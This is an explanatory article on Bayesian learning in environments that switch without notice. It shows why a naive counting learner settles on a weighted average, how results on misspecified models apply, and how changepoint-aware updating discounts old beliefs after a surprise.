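# Bayesian learning in switching environments: why ignoring the switches yields an average, and how discounting old beliefs after a surprise corrects it

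## Bayesian counting and environments that switch

Bayesian learning is a method of revising beliefs using evidence. The learner, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. Every observation raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of the rest. Statisticians use the method to estimate unknown quantities, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model how people and animals learn. In the simplest textbook form, the learner assumes that one unchanging process produces all the observations, such as repeated tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

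Things worth learning about often change. A patch of ground rich in food in spring may be bare by autumn, and an opponent at cards may switch tactics halfway through the evening. Suppose the world alternates between two or more environments, but the learner does not know this and keeps applying Bayes' rule as if there were only one. What does the learner believe in the long run?

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner posed the question in this form in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, a 2016 preprint whose final version appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2018. Their simulated learner explored a maze that switched between two layouts from time to time without notice. For comparison, they ran what they called a naive Bayesian learner, which assumed a single stable environment and ended up believing in a weighted average of the two layouts. The naive learner's arithmetic is correct, but all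 its hypotheses describe a world that never switches. Statisticians call such a set of hypotheses a misspecified model because it does not include the process that generates the data.

### Bayes' rule as an update

Take a room with two exits, left and right. The learner enters it again and again, and on each visit one of the two doors opens and the learner leaves through it. Let θ (theta) be the probability that the left door opens. The learner does not know θ, so it holds a belief about it, meaning a weight for each possible value, with all the weights adding up to 1. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one after an observation x:

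new weight of θ = p(x | θ) × old weight of θ ÷ p(x)

The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of the observation x if θ were the true value. The divisor p(x) is the average of these likelihoods over all values of θ, using the old weights.

Suppose that θ can only be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and that the learner gives each value a weight of one third. The left door opens. The likelihoods are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.5, and the new weights are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. If the left door opens a second time, the weights become 0.01, 0.23 and 0.76, so two observations have nearly ruled out the lowest value. Dividing by the average likelihood makes the weights add up to 1, and that average is also the probability that the learner gave to "left" before the door opened. The definition of surprise below uses this probability.

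### Counting

θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the learner starts with equal weight on every value, each left exit multiplies the weight of θ by θ, and each right exit multiplies it by 1 − θ. After L left exits and R right exits, the belief is therefore proportional to θ^L(1 − θ)^R, which makes it a Beta distribution, written Beta(L + 1, R + 1). The starting belief is Beta(1, 1). The learner only needs to store the two counts, and applies Bayes' rule by adding 1 to one of them after each exit.

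The mean of the belief, (L + 1) ÷ (L + R + 2), is also the probability that the learner gives to a left exit on the next visit. This formula is called Laplace's rule of succession, and Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt prove it for coin tosses in *laplace rule of succession*.

The extra 1s are the prior weight, and they act like observations made before the first visit. A learner may start with more of them. In the lecture slides *Discrete Binary Distributions*, Rasmussen (2016) compares a learner that starts from Beta(1, 1) with one that starts from Beta(3, 3). After a single success, the first predicts another success with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 4/7. The difference shrinks with more observations. After 90 left exits in 100 visits, the two learners would predict another left exit with probabilities 0.892 and 0.877.

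With more than two outcomes, the same scheme needs one number for each outcome. The belief is then a Dirichlet distribution. Its numbers, called Dirichlet counts, are each outcome's prior weight plus the number of times the learner has seen that outcome. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the counts. For example, suppose a room has three exits, each with a prior weight of 1. A learner that has left four times by the first door and once by each of the others has counts of 5, 2 and 2, and estimates the probabilities as 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

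Counting also works when the next event depends on the present one. A transition probability is the probability of moving to a particular next state from the present state. Maheu, Dehaene and Meyniel (2019), in *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans*, explain the idea using a string of thirteen sounds of two types, with five of the first type, then six of the second, then two more of the first. The first type makes up 7/13 of the string, so the mixture is nearly even. However, of the six sounds that come right after a sound of the first type, only one is of the second type, so the frequency of that transition is 1/6. The frequency of the opposite transition is also 1/6, which means the string is strongly repetitive.

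To learn such probabilities, the learner keeps a separate row of Dirichlet counts for each current state and updates only the row of the state it has just left. In the example, the row for the first type would hold a count of 6 for repetition and 2 for a change, so the estimated probability of a change would be 2/8. The prior raises this estimate from 0.17 to 0.25 because there are few data. The number of counts grows quickly with the number of states. The maze of Faraji and colleagues has 16 rooms, and their learner keeps 16 × 15 = 240 counts. The room with two exits is a convenient example because it needs only one row.

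### Why the estimate slows down

Let n be the total of the counts, prior weight included, and let m be the present estimate for the left exit, so that the left count is n × m. Write x = 1 for a left exit and x = 0 for a right exit. After one more visit the estimate is (n × m + x) ÷ (n + 1), which rearranges to

new estimate = m + (x − m) ÷ (n + 1)

The estimate moves towards the latest observation by a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the gap between them, or about 1/n once n is large. This fraction follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption that θ never changes, not from a setting in the learner. Under that assumption, the first visit is as informative about θ as the latest, so all visits get equal weight. The table shows a learner that starts from Beta(1, 1) in a room where nine exits in ten are to the left.

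| Visits so far | Belief | Estimate for left | Weight of next observation | Fall in estimate after one right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 1/13 | 0.064 |
| 100 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.892 | 1/103 | 0.0087 |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 101) | 0.899 | 1/1,003 | 0.0009 |

In a stable environment, it helps that each new observation moves the estimate less as observations accumulate, because single observations are noisy and an estimate that jumped with each one would never settle. But this also means that an experienced learner barely responds to new evidence when the environment changes. The right exits that occur after a change matter most, yet they count no more than the stray right exits that came before it.

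### Environments, change points and hazard rates

An environment, also called a regime, is the fixed set of probabilities that generates what the learner observes during some period. In the running example, the left door opens with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. The learner starts from Beta(1, 1) and makes 100 visits in A, of which 90 end at the left door and 10 at the right. Its belief is now Beta(91, 11), with a mean of 0.892 and a standard deviation of 0.031. The room then switches to environment B without notice.

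A change point is a moment when the environment switches. Here it falls at visit 101. The hazard rate is the probability of a switch at each step, and its inverse is the average length of a stay. If the two-exit room has a hazard rate of 0.01, stays last 100 visits on average, but they vary widely, and the chance that one outlasts 100 visits is about 0.37. In another simulation, where the learner had to track a shifting average, Faraji and colleagues set the hazard rate at 0.066, or about one change every 15 steps on average.

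The hazard rate can differ between the two environments. If A switches to B with probability 0.01 per visit and B switches to A with probability 0.03, the room spends 0.03 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03), or three quarters, of its time in A.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) describes the model of change that many studies of learning assume. At each step the environment changes with a fixed probability. If it changes, θ takes a new value drawn from the starting distribution, independently of the old one; otherwise θ stays the same. The two-exit room differs from this model only in that it returns to environments the learner has already met. Under the model, a learner that detects a change can discard its old counts because they give no information about the new θ. In the two-exit room, the counts from A are misleading during B but become useful again as soon as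 A returns.

The naive learner has what *Human Inferences about Sequences* (Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene, 2016) calls a "fixed belief". It assumes that the probability of a change is exactly zero, so learning reduces to counting, and the learner cannot adapt to recent events. Counting also ignores the order of the observations. Ninety left exits and ten right exits lead to Beta(91, 11) whether the right exits were scattered through the hundred visits or came in one unbroken run at the end, even though such a run is the best evidence of a switch that the learner could get.

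The first ten visits in B typically produce nine right exits and one left. An observer who knew the probabilities of both environments would find that record about 43 million times more probable under B than under A. But the naive learner adds the ten exits to its counts, arrives at Beta(92, 20), and lowers its estimate for the left door only from 0.892 to 0.821.

### Shannon surprise and KL divergence

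Two measures quantify how badly the belief now fits. The Shannon surprise of a single observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave it beforehand, which is the divisor in Bayes' rule. At visit 101 the learner expects a left exit with probability 0.892, so a left exit would have a Shannon surprise of 0.11, and a right exit has 2.23. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Maheu and colleagues use base 2, which gives 3.21 bits for the same right exit.

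For a learner that allows for change, Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish two versions of the measure. In one, the prediction includes the chance that the environment has just switched, and in the other it does not. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and even odds between the doors after a switch, including this chance lowers the surprise of the right exit from 2.23 to 2.19. For the naive learner, the two versions are the same.

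Shannon surprise does not account for confidence. A learner at Beta(1, 1), which has seen no visits, and a learner at Beta(101, 101), which has seen 200, both give the left door a probability of one half, so both have a surprise of 0.69 whichever door opens. Faraji and colleagues consider this a defect, arguing that someone with no firm opinion has little to be surprised about, and they built a measure that accounts for confidence. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 18 definitions of surprise in the literature.

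Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short, compares two whole distributions. It is the average extra Shannon surprise that a learner incurs by predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

KL(p, q) = sum over outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Predicting even odds when the truth is environment A adds 0.37 nats of expected log loss per visit, while predicting A's probabilities when the truth is even odds adds 0.51.

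Even a learner that knew environment A perfectly would have an average surprise of 0.325 nats per visit, because the doors open at random. The naive learner at Beta(91, 11) averages only 0.0003 nats more than that while the room stays in A. After the switch to B, its extra surprise jumps to 1.69 nats per visit, and ten visits later it is still 1.25. A learner that had reset to Beta(1, 1) at the change point and seen the same ten exits would be at Beta(2, 10), with an extra surprise of 0.02. But resetting in the middle of a stay in A would raise a learner's extra surprise on the next visit from 0.0003 to 0.37.

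## Why a learner that ignores switches settles on an average

After one switch, the naive learner's estimate for the left door is badly out of date and recovers slowly. If the room keeps switching, each new stay in an environment moves the estimate less, and it approaches a value between the correct estimates for the two environments. For a learner that keeps Dirichlet counts, the proof uses only arithmetic and the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches their expected value.

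### The proof for Dirichlet counts

Take one room. Let a be the sum of the prior weights and n the number of visits so far, so that the room's counts add up to a + n. Dividing an exit's count by this sum gives a weighted average:

estimate = a/(a + n) × prior estimate + n/(a + n) × observed frequency

The weight of the prior estimate shrinks towards zero. A learner that starts from Beta(1, 1) has a = 2, so after 2,000 visits the prior has a weight of 0.001, and the estimate nearly equals the observed frequency.

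An observer who knew the environment on every visit could split that frequency in two:

observed frequency = share of visits in A × frequency in A + share of visits in B × frequency in B

In environment A, each visit is an independent draw with a probability of 0.9 for the left door, so the frequency of the left door tends to 0.9 in A, and likewise to 0.1 in B. If the share of visits made in A tends to w, the estimate tends to w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.1. More environments add more terms to the sum, and with more exits the same argument applies to each exit. An environment that the learner meets only a finite number of times drops out because its share of the visits tends to zero.

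The proof holds whether the switches come at fixed intervals, at random, or in reaction to earlier exits, provided that the environment on a visit does not depend on the exit about to open. If the shares never settle, the estimate does not converge, but it still follows the average of the true probabilities over all visits so far.

### Visits, not time

The average weights each environment by its share of visits to the room, which can differ from its share of time. Suppose the two-exit room is part of a larger building, and the learner spends equal time in environments A and B. It visits the room on 30% of its steps in A and 10% in B. Three quarters of its visits then happen in A, so its estimate for the left door tends to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Weighting by time would give 0.50.

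Faraji and colleagues describe the weights as fractions of time. In their maze, where the naive learner's estimates approached the midpoint of the two layouts, this is equivalent to weighting by visits to each room. Each room has four doors that are equally likely to open, and four neighbours whose doors lead back to it, so in the long run the learner spends a sixteenth of its time in every room under either layout. The two weightings could differ in a building with dead ends.

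Each room's row of counts also has its own weights. If the learner visits a room mostly in A, that room's row ends up close to A's probabilities, and likewise for B. The full table of transition probabilities may therefore not match any single blend of the two environments.

When the learner chooses where to go, its beliefs affect the weights. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that picks an action in each period, sees a consequence, and applies Bayes' rule to a set of hypotheses that may all be wrong. They show that the agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best given how often it has taken each action so far. Those frequencies depend in turn on its beliefs. In some of their examples the actions never settle but their frequencies do, and in others the frequencies also keep changing.

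### How false confidence grows

Suppose the learner's belief is Beta(91, 11) after its 100 visits in A, and the room then switches to B for good. After m visits in B, about a tenth of them ending at the left door, the estimate is about (91 + 0.1m) ÷ (102 + m). It takes 100 visits to fall to 0.5 and about 706 to fall to 0.2. The delay grows in proportion to the number of visits in A, so a learner with 1,000 visits there would need about 7,000 visits in B to reach 0.2.

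That learner eventually reaches the correct value for B, because the share of its visits made in B tends to 1. In a room that keeps alternating between A and B, the learner instead becomes increasingly certain of a value that is wrong in both environments. The table assumes equal numbers of visits to A and B, with the typical number of exits on each side.

| Visits in each environment | Belief | Standard deviation | Distance to either true value, in standard deviations | Estimate after 100 more visits in A |
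|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(11, 11) | 0.104 | 4 | 0.828 |
| 100 | Beta(101, 101) | 0.035 | 11 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 | Beta(1001, 1001) | 0.011 | 36 | 0.519 |
| 10,000 | Beta(10001, 10001) | 0.0035 | 113 | 0.502 |

The standard deviation of a Beta belief with mean m and total count n is √(m(1 − m) / (n + 1)). Every visit adds 1 to n, whichever door opens, and m(1 − m) is never more than 0.25. The standard deviation therefore shrinks in the long run, even if the observations fit the belief badly.

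A single surprising observation can increase a Bayesian learner's uncertainty. At Beta(91, 11), a right exit raises the standard deviation from 0.0306 to 0.0315, because it moves the mean m towards the middle, where m(1 − m) is larger. Over many visits the growing count outweighs such increases, but the stronger claim by Faraji and colleagues, that Bayes' rule reduces uncertainty at each step no matter how surprising the observation is, is not quite right for single steps.

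The small standard deviation measures how precisely the learner has located the best single probability for the data, which is 0.5 for a room that divides its time equally between A and B. The learner can't test whether any single probability describes the room, because every hypothesis it considers assumes that one does.

### The price per visit

At an estimate of 0.5, the learner's extra surprise is 0.37 nats per visit in environment A and, by symmetry, the same in B. In general, the extra surprise per visit is the sum of the KL divergences from each environment to the average, weighted by each environment's share of visits. Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the environments.

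The learner predicts worse in the environment it visits less often. If three quarters of its visits are to A, a learner with an estimate of 0.70 loses 0.12 nats per visit in A and 0.79 in B, an average of 0.29.

Even so, no other unchanging prediction does better. For any fixed prediction q,

average extra loss of q = Jensen-Shannon divergence + KL(average, q)

The second term is zero only if q is the average. With equal shares, for example, always predicting A's probabilities adds no loss in A and 1.76 nats per visit in B. The mean extra loss is 0.88 nats, of which 0.37 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.51 comes from predicting A's probabilities instead of the average.

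### The general theorem

The counting learner's behavior is a special case of a result about misspecified models. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief in the long run stays within a set called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the data. This set contains only the true hypothesis if the model is correct, but may contain several hypotheses otherwise. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the belief converges to a single point, and found that exponential models, which include the counting learner's hypotheses, behave well.

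The law of large numbers explains why. Compare two hypotheses, θ and θ*, after a series of independent observations. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of θ against θ* = prior log-odds + sum over observations of ln(p(x | θ) ÷ p(x | θ*))

The average term in the sum tends to its expected value, KL(truth, θ*) − KL(truth, θ). If θ* is nearer to the truth, this value is negative, and the odds of θ shrink exponentially with the number of observations. This holds even if both hypotheses are false.

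In the two-exit room with equal shares, left exits make up half of the data, and θ = 0.9 is 0.51 nats per visit further from the data's distribution than θ = 0.5. After 2,000 visits, the odds favor 0.5 over 0.9 by about 10^444 to 1, although 0.9 was the true value on half of the visits.

With a finite number of hypotheses, this is nearly a complete proof. With infinitely many, there may always be some hypothesis that has been lucky so far. Shalizi (2009), *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives the extreme example of the hypothesis that the sequence seen so far will repeat forever. It fits the past perfectly and usually fails soon afterwards, but by then there is a new hypothesis of the same kind, based on the longer sequence. A proof has to limit the prior weight of such hypotheses.

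Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove the theorem for independent draws under two main conditions, which also determine how fast belief concentrates. The prior must give enough weight to hypotheses close to the one nearest the truth, and the set of hypotheses must not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof of similar results and show by examples that enough prior weight close to the nearest hypothesis does not by itself guarantee convergence.

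### What switching data must satisfy

Observations from a switching room are not independent, since another left exit is much more likely after ten left exits than after ten right exits. Shalizi replaces independence with the weaker assumption that each hypothesis's log-likelihood per step, measured relative to the true process, converges to a limit. Under some further conditions on how the prior suits the data, belief then concentrates on the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the true process grows most slowly.

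For the counting learner, the log-likelihood per step of a value θ is f × ln θ + (1 − f) × ln(1 − θ), where f is the frequency of left exits so far. This value settles if f settles, which happens when the shares of visits settle. Constant hazard rates above zero are enough for the shares to settle.

The estimate does not settle if each stay is twice as long as the one before. Suppose the room spends 100 visits in A, then 200 in B, 400 in A, 800 in B, and so on. At the ends of the stays, the share of visits made in A alternates between about one third and two thirds. The estimate therefore swings between about 0.37 and 0.63 forever, while its standard deviation keeps shrinking. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed when a hypothesis's past likelihood is no guide to its future results.

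The limit can also differ from one history to another. Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin on the first day to decide whether the room will spend 80% or 20% of its visits in A. The estimate then tends to 0.74 or 0.26, not to 0.50, the average over the two outcomes of the toss. Shalizi notes that the results then apply to each outcome separately. If A can switch to B but B never switches back, the limit is B's own value of 0.1.

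Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend their proof to independent observations that follow different distributions under different conditions. They assume that the same hypothesis is nearest to the truth under every condition. A learner can satisfy this assumption if it sees a label for the current environment and its hypotheses contain a separate probability for each label. The naive learner cannot, because the nearest value is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B.

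### When the limit is not an average

The learner settles on the hypothesis nearest to the average of the environments, because the average itself may not be among its hypotheses. Suppose that each environment produces numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, centred at −10 in A and at 10 in B. The learner assumes a single normal distribution of the same width and has to find its centre. If the two environments are equally common, the nearest hypothesis is centred at 0. This is the average of the two centres, but the resulting distribution has one peak at 0, while the average of the two distributions has separate peaks near −10 and 10. The learner predicts that 38% of the numbers will fall within 2 units of zero, but only about 2% do.

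A larger set of hypotheses can bring the learner closer to the truth without any concept of an environment. Suppose the two-exit learner keeps separate counts for visits that follow a left exit and visits that follow a right exit. If the room switches with a hazard rate of 0.01 in both directions, a left exit follows another left exit with probability 0.81, and the learner's estimate converges to this number. Its average surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.48 nats per visit, although it still assumes that its transition probabilities never change.

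Shalizi works through a similar case, in which a process with two hidden states produces blocks of 1s, always of even length, separated by blocks of 0s. The learner considers rules of every length, each using a fixed number of past steps, but none describes the process exactly. Its belief never settles, because a longer rule always fits better, yet its predictions converge to the correct ones. However, it always gives some probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which cannot occur.

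A learner with too few hypotheses does worse than one that predicts the average. If it considers only "always A" and "always B" and starts with even odds, each left exit adds ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 to the log-odds of A, and each right exit subtracts 2.20. The log-odds rise by an average of 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 per visit in environment A and fall by 1.76 in B.

If 60% of the visits are in A, the log-odds of A rise by an average of 0.2 × 1.76 = 0.35 per visit. After 1,000 visits they are about 352, and it would take 200 consecutive visits in B to bring them back to zero. The learner becomes certain of A and gives the left door a probability of 0.9 on every visit. This adds 1.76 nats to its expected log loss on each visit in B, or 0.70 per visit averaged over all visits. Predicting the average, 0.58, would add 0.36.

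When A and B each take up half the visits, the two candidates are equally close to the truth and the log-odds have no long-run trend. Suppose each stay lasts exactly 100 visits and the first is in A. The log-odds climb to about 176 in A and fall back to about zero in B, so the learner remains convinced of A through almost the whole stay in B. Chance differences in the number of left exits also accumulate over repeated rounds of A and B. After about ninety rounds, these differences typically shift the log-odds by as much as the swing within a round. The learner can then stay certain of one candidate through many switches before chance moves it to the other. Berk had already shown by example that a belief need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth.

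In both cases, the learner would predict better if it kept some weight on each candidate. Shalizi makes this point about wrong hypotheses in general. Under log loss, the belief-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions does at least as well as the hypotheses do on average, and its advantage is larger when they disagree more. A learner that becomes certain of one candidate loses this advantage.

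### Conservative updating

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, a paper that they revised in October 2025, study a learner that keeps it. The learner moves only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes:

new belief = (1 − k) × old belief + k × Bayesian update

Phillips and Edwards introduced this rule in 1966, and it can describe people who react too weakly to evidence. In the main theorem, the weight k shrinks as the number of observations n grows, for example as 1/n or 1/√n. It must shrink slowly enough that the learner keeps responding to new observations, and fast enough that the noise dies out.

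The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that there are finitely many candidates and outcomes, and that every candidate gives every outcome nonzero probability. Under these assumptions, the learner's prediction converges to the mixture of candidates nearest to the truth in KL divergence. A Bayesian learner with the same candidates converges to the nearest single candidate.

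The two-candidate learner shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each exit is independently left with probability 0.58, the average for a room that is in A on 60% of visits. When the learner is nearly certain of A, Bayes' rule multiplies the small remaining weight on B by about 9 after a right exit and by about 1/9 after a left exit. Left exits are more common, so the product of these factors tends to zero over many visits, even though the average factor is 0.42 × 9 + 0.58 ÷ 9 = 3.84, which is greater than 1.

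The conservative learner applies only a small part of each factor. Because the steps are small, the average factor determines whether the weight on B grows or shrinks, and here it makes the weight grow. The growth stops when the expected Bayesian update equals the current belief, which happens when the belief in A is 0.6 and the prediction for a left exit is 0.58.

The proof in Bervoets and colleagues generalises this. On average, each small step improves the log score of the learner's prediction. The hard part is showing that the belief cannot get stuck at a single candidate or mixture when a better mixture exists.

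The result depends on how the learner limits its updates. If k is constant, the belief need not settle, and in one simulation the prediction keeps oscillating around the true probability. The smaller k is, the more time the belief spends near the best mixture. Generalized Bayes, another cautious rule, raises the likelihood to a power below 1, and this learner still converges to the same single candidate as an ordinary Bayesian. In the two-candidate example, the power makes each change in the log-odds smaller but leaves the direction of the drift the same.

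Better predictions do not always mean a better idea of which candidate is true. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, a signal appears with probability 2/3 in the true state, but the learner assumes 9/10 for that state and 1/10 for the other. The Bayesian learner correctly becomes certain of the true state, while the conservative learner's belief in it settles at 17/24. If the learner swaps the two probabilities, the Bayesian becomes certain of the false state, and the conservative learner's belief in the true one settles at 7/24. A belief that settles between the candidates is also a sign that none of them is correct, and Bervoets and colleagues suggest using it as a test for misspecification.

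A room with long stays breaks the assumption of independent draws, so the theorem does not cover it. The limit may well be the same if the shares of visits settle, because a stay of a given length moves the belief less and less as k shrinks. A counting learner would reach the limit of 0.58 by itself. Conservative updating makes up for having too few candidates, but it does not help the learner follow the switches.

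### The case for keeping the average

A learner that has to make the same prediction on every visit can do no better than predict the average, and a learner that counts exits can get close to this without knowing the shares in advance. Let C be the number of sequences of n exits with exactly L left exits. A learner that starts from Beta(1, 1) gives each of these sequences a probability of 1 ÷ ((n + 1) × C). No fixed θ can give any of them more than 1 ÷ C, because it gives them all the same probability and the total cannot exceed 1.

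The learner's total log loss is therefore at most ln(n + 1) nats above that of the best fixed θ chosen in hindsight. Over 2,000 visits this bound is 7.6 nats, or less than 0.004 per visit, for any sequence of exits, with or without switches. Shalizi proves that, for more general hypotheses, the learner's log score per step approaches the best any of its hypotheses can achieve in the long run.

How much a learner could gain by tracking the environment depends on how often it switches. Suppose the hazard rate h is the same in both directions, and the learner knows h, the probabilities in both environments, and which environment was in force on the previous visit. Its best estimate for the left door is then 0.9 − 0.8h after a visit in A and 0.1 + 0.8h after a visit in B. A learner that has to infer the environment from the exits cannot do better than this on average, which limits how much it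 can gain over predicting the average.

| Hazard rate | Average stay, in visits | Most that a learner can save over the average prediction, in nats per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

At a hazard rate of 0.5, the environment on each visit is effectively chosen by a fair coin toss. The exits are then independent draws with a probability of 0.5, so the naive learner's assumption of one unchanging environment describes them exactly. At 0.3, following the switches could reduce the prediction loss by at most 0.05 nats per visit, and by less if the learner had to estimate the hazard rate and both sets of probabilities. At 0.01, following the switches could remove up to 0.35 of the 0.37 nats of extra loss that come from predicting the average.

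## Exact Bayesian learning when change is expected

A learner can track the switches and still obey Bayes' rule. The naive learner updates correctly, but its hypotheses leave out rooms that switch. If the hypotheses include such rooms, Bayes' rule itself makes the learner discount its old counts when new exits fit them badly.

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove this in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) for the usual model of change, in which each switch draws a new θ from the prior, here Beta(1, 1). The learner knows the hazard rate h and the prior but cannot see the switches.

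### The exact update

Before the next door opens, the learner has to allow for a switch since the last visit. Its belief about the next value of θ is therefore

expected belief = (1 − h) × old belief + h × prior

When the door opens, Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood of the observation and divides by the total. Each of the two parts can be worked out separately. The old belief times the likelihood is the ordinary update, scaled by the probability P_old that the old belief gave to the observation. The prior times the likelihood is the belief of a learner that starts afresh and has seen only this observation, scaled by the probability P_prior that the prior gave to it. The result is

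new belief = (1 − γ) × ordinary update + γ × fresh start

γ = h × P_prior ÷ ((1 − h) × P_old + h × P_prior)

The weight γ (gamma) is the adaptation rate. It is also the probability, given all the exits so far, that the room switched just before the latest one.

Liakoni and colleagues express γ using two other numbers. The Bayes factor surprise, S = P_prior ÷ P_old, measures how much better the prior predicted the observation than the present belief did. The number m = h ÷ (1 − h) is the odds of a switch before the learner sees the observation. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (1 − h) × P_old gives

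γ = mS ÷ (1 + mS)

This derivation is exact for any prior and any kind of observation. If h is 0, γ is always 0 and the learner is the naive learner. As h approaches 1, γ also approaches 1, and the learner keeps only its latest observation. Between these extremes, the same S produces a larger γ in a room that switches more often.

S compares how well the two beliefs predicted the observation, so an improbable observation need not have a high S. Suppose the room also has a hatch that opens once in a thousand visits in every environment. When it opens, its Shannon surprise is 6.9 nats, but S is 1 because the prior and the present belief gave it the same probability.

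Liakoni and colleagues also show that γ equals h × e^D, where D is the observation's Shannon surprise under the current belief, allowing for a switch, minus its Shannon surprise under the prior. For a right exit when the belief is Beta(91, 11) and h = 0.01, D is 2.19 − 0.69 = 1.50, so γ = 0.045.

### Three right exits in a row

The table shows what happens to the learner at Beta(91, 11) with h = 0.01 if the next four exits are all to the right. For simplicity, we assume the learner is sure that all its counts come from the present stay, although an exact learner would also give some weight to switches during the first 100 visits.

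| Right exits in a row | S | γ | Probability of a change since the run began | Estimate for left | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.859 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.035 | 0.239 | 0.729 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.018 | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.009 | 0.919 | 0.229 | 0.858 |

S falls with each right exit, while the probability of a change rises. S only concerns a switch just before the latest exit, whereas the probability of a change covers the whole run. As the learner puts more weight on a change, it gives the next right exit a higher probability, from 0.108 for the first to 0.141, 0.271 and 0.564 for the next three. Under the prior, this probability is always 0.5, so S keeps falling and eventually drops below 1.

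Most of the growing probability of a switch goes to a switch just before the first right exit. That hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.045. It gives the second right exit a probability of 2/3 and the third 3/4, compared with only 0.117 and 0.125 under the hypothesis of no switch. Bayes' rule therefore raises its weight to 0.20 after the second right exit and 0.55 after the third. The three values of γ add up to only 0.10, so a learner that judged each visit separately would have missed most of the evidence.

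If a left exit follows the first right exit, the suspicion of a change fades. The estimate falls from 0.892 to 0.859 after the right exit and recovers to 0.877 after the left exit, compared with 0.885 for the naive learner. Longer runs of right exits that occur by chance cause larger errors. A stay of 100 visits in environment A has about an 8% chance of containing three right exits in a row, after which the learner would wrongly favor a change until enough left exits followed.

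### A bound for any sequence of exits

The learner also does well in the two-exit room, although that room returns to old values of θ instead of drawing new ones. The probability the learner assigns to a whole sequence of exits is a sum over all possible histories of switches, each weighted by its prior probability, so it is at least as large as the term for the true history.

In that term, each switch adds −ln h nats of log loss, and each step without a switch adds −ln(1 − h). Learning θ during a stay of n visits adds at most ln(n + 1), the same bound that applies to a counting learner in a room that never changes.

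Suppose the room makes 20 stays of 100 visits each, and h is 0.01. Over the 2,000 visits, the learner loses at most 199.7 nats more than an observer who picked the best θ for every stay in hindsight, or 0.10 nats per visit. The 19 switches account for 87.5 nats of this bound, the other 1,980 steps for 19.9, and learning the 20 values for 92.3. The naive learner loses about 0.37 nats per visit more than the same observer.

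### Run lengths

After three right exits, the learner's belief is a weighted sum of four Beta distributions:

| Last switch | Belief | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Beta(91, 14) | 0.34 |
| At the first right exit | Beta(1, 4) | 0.55 |
| At the second right exit | Beta(1, 3) | 0.08 |
| At the third right exit | Beta(1, 2) | 0.02 |

A sum of different Beta distributions is not a Beta distribution, so a single pair of counts can't represent this belief. The learner needs one pair for each possible run length, the number of steps since the last change point.

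Only the most recent switch matters for estimating the current θ, because the value of θ after a switch is independent of everything before it. Over 100 visits, the learner therefore has to consider only 100 possible starts for the present stay, instead of about 6 × 10^29 possible histories of switches.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, turned this into an algorithm that repeats the same steps for each observation:

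1. Each run length predicts the observation from its own counts.
2. The learner multiplies the weight of each run length by the probability it gave to the observation.
3. A share h of every weight moves to run length zero, and the rest moves to a run length one step longer.
4. The learner rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 and adds the observation to the counts of every run that includes it. Run length zero starts with the prior's counts.

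The next prediction is the average of the predictions for each run length, using the new weights. Adams and MacKay place the switch after the observation rather than before it, so run length zero always has weight h. The next observation changes this weight to γ, which in the example is 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 0.112 = 0.045, as before.

In this form, the hazard rate can also depend on the run length. If every stay lasts between 91 and 110 visits, with each length equally likely, the hazard rate is zero for the first 90 visits, then 1/20, then 1/19, and so on up to 1. A learner that knew this would ignore a run of right exits early in a stay but react strongly to the same run near its end.

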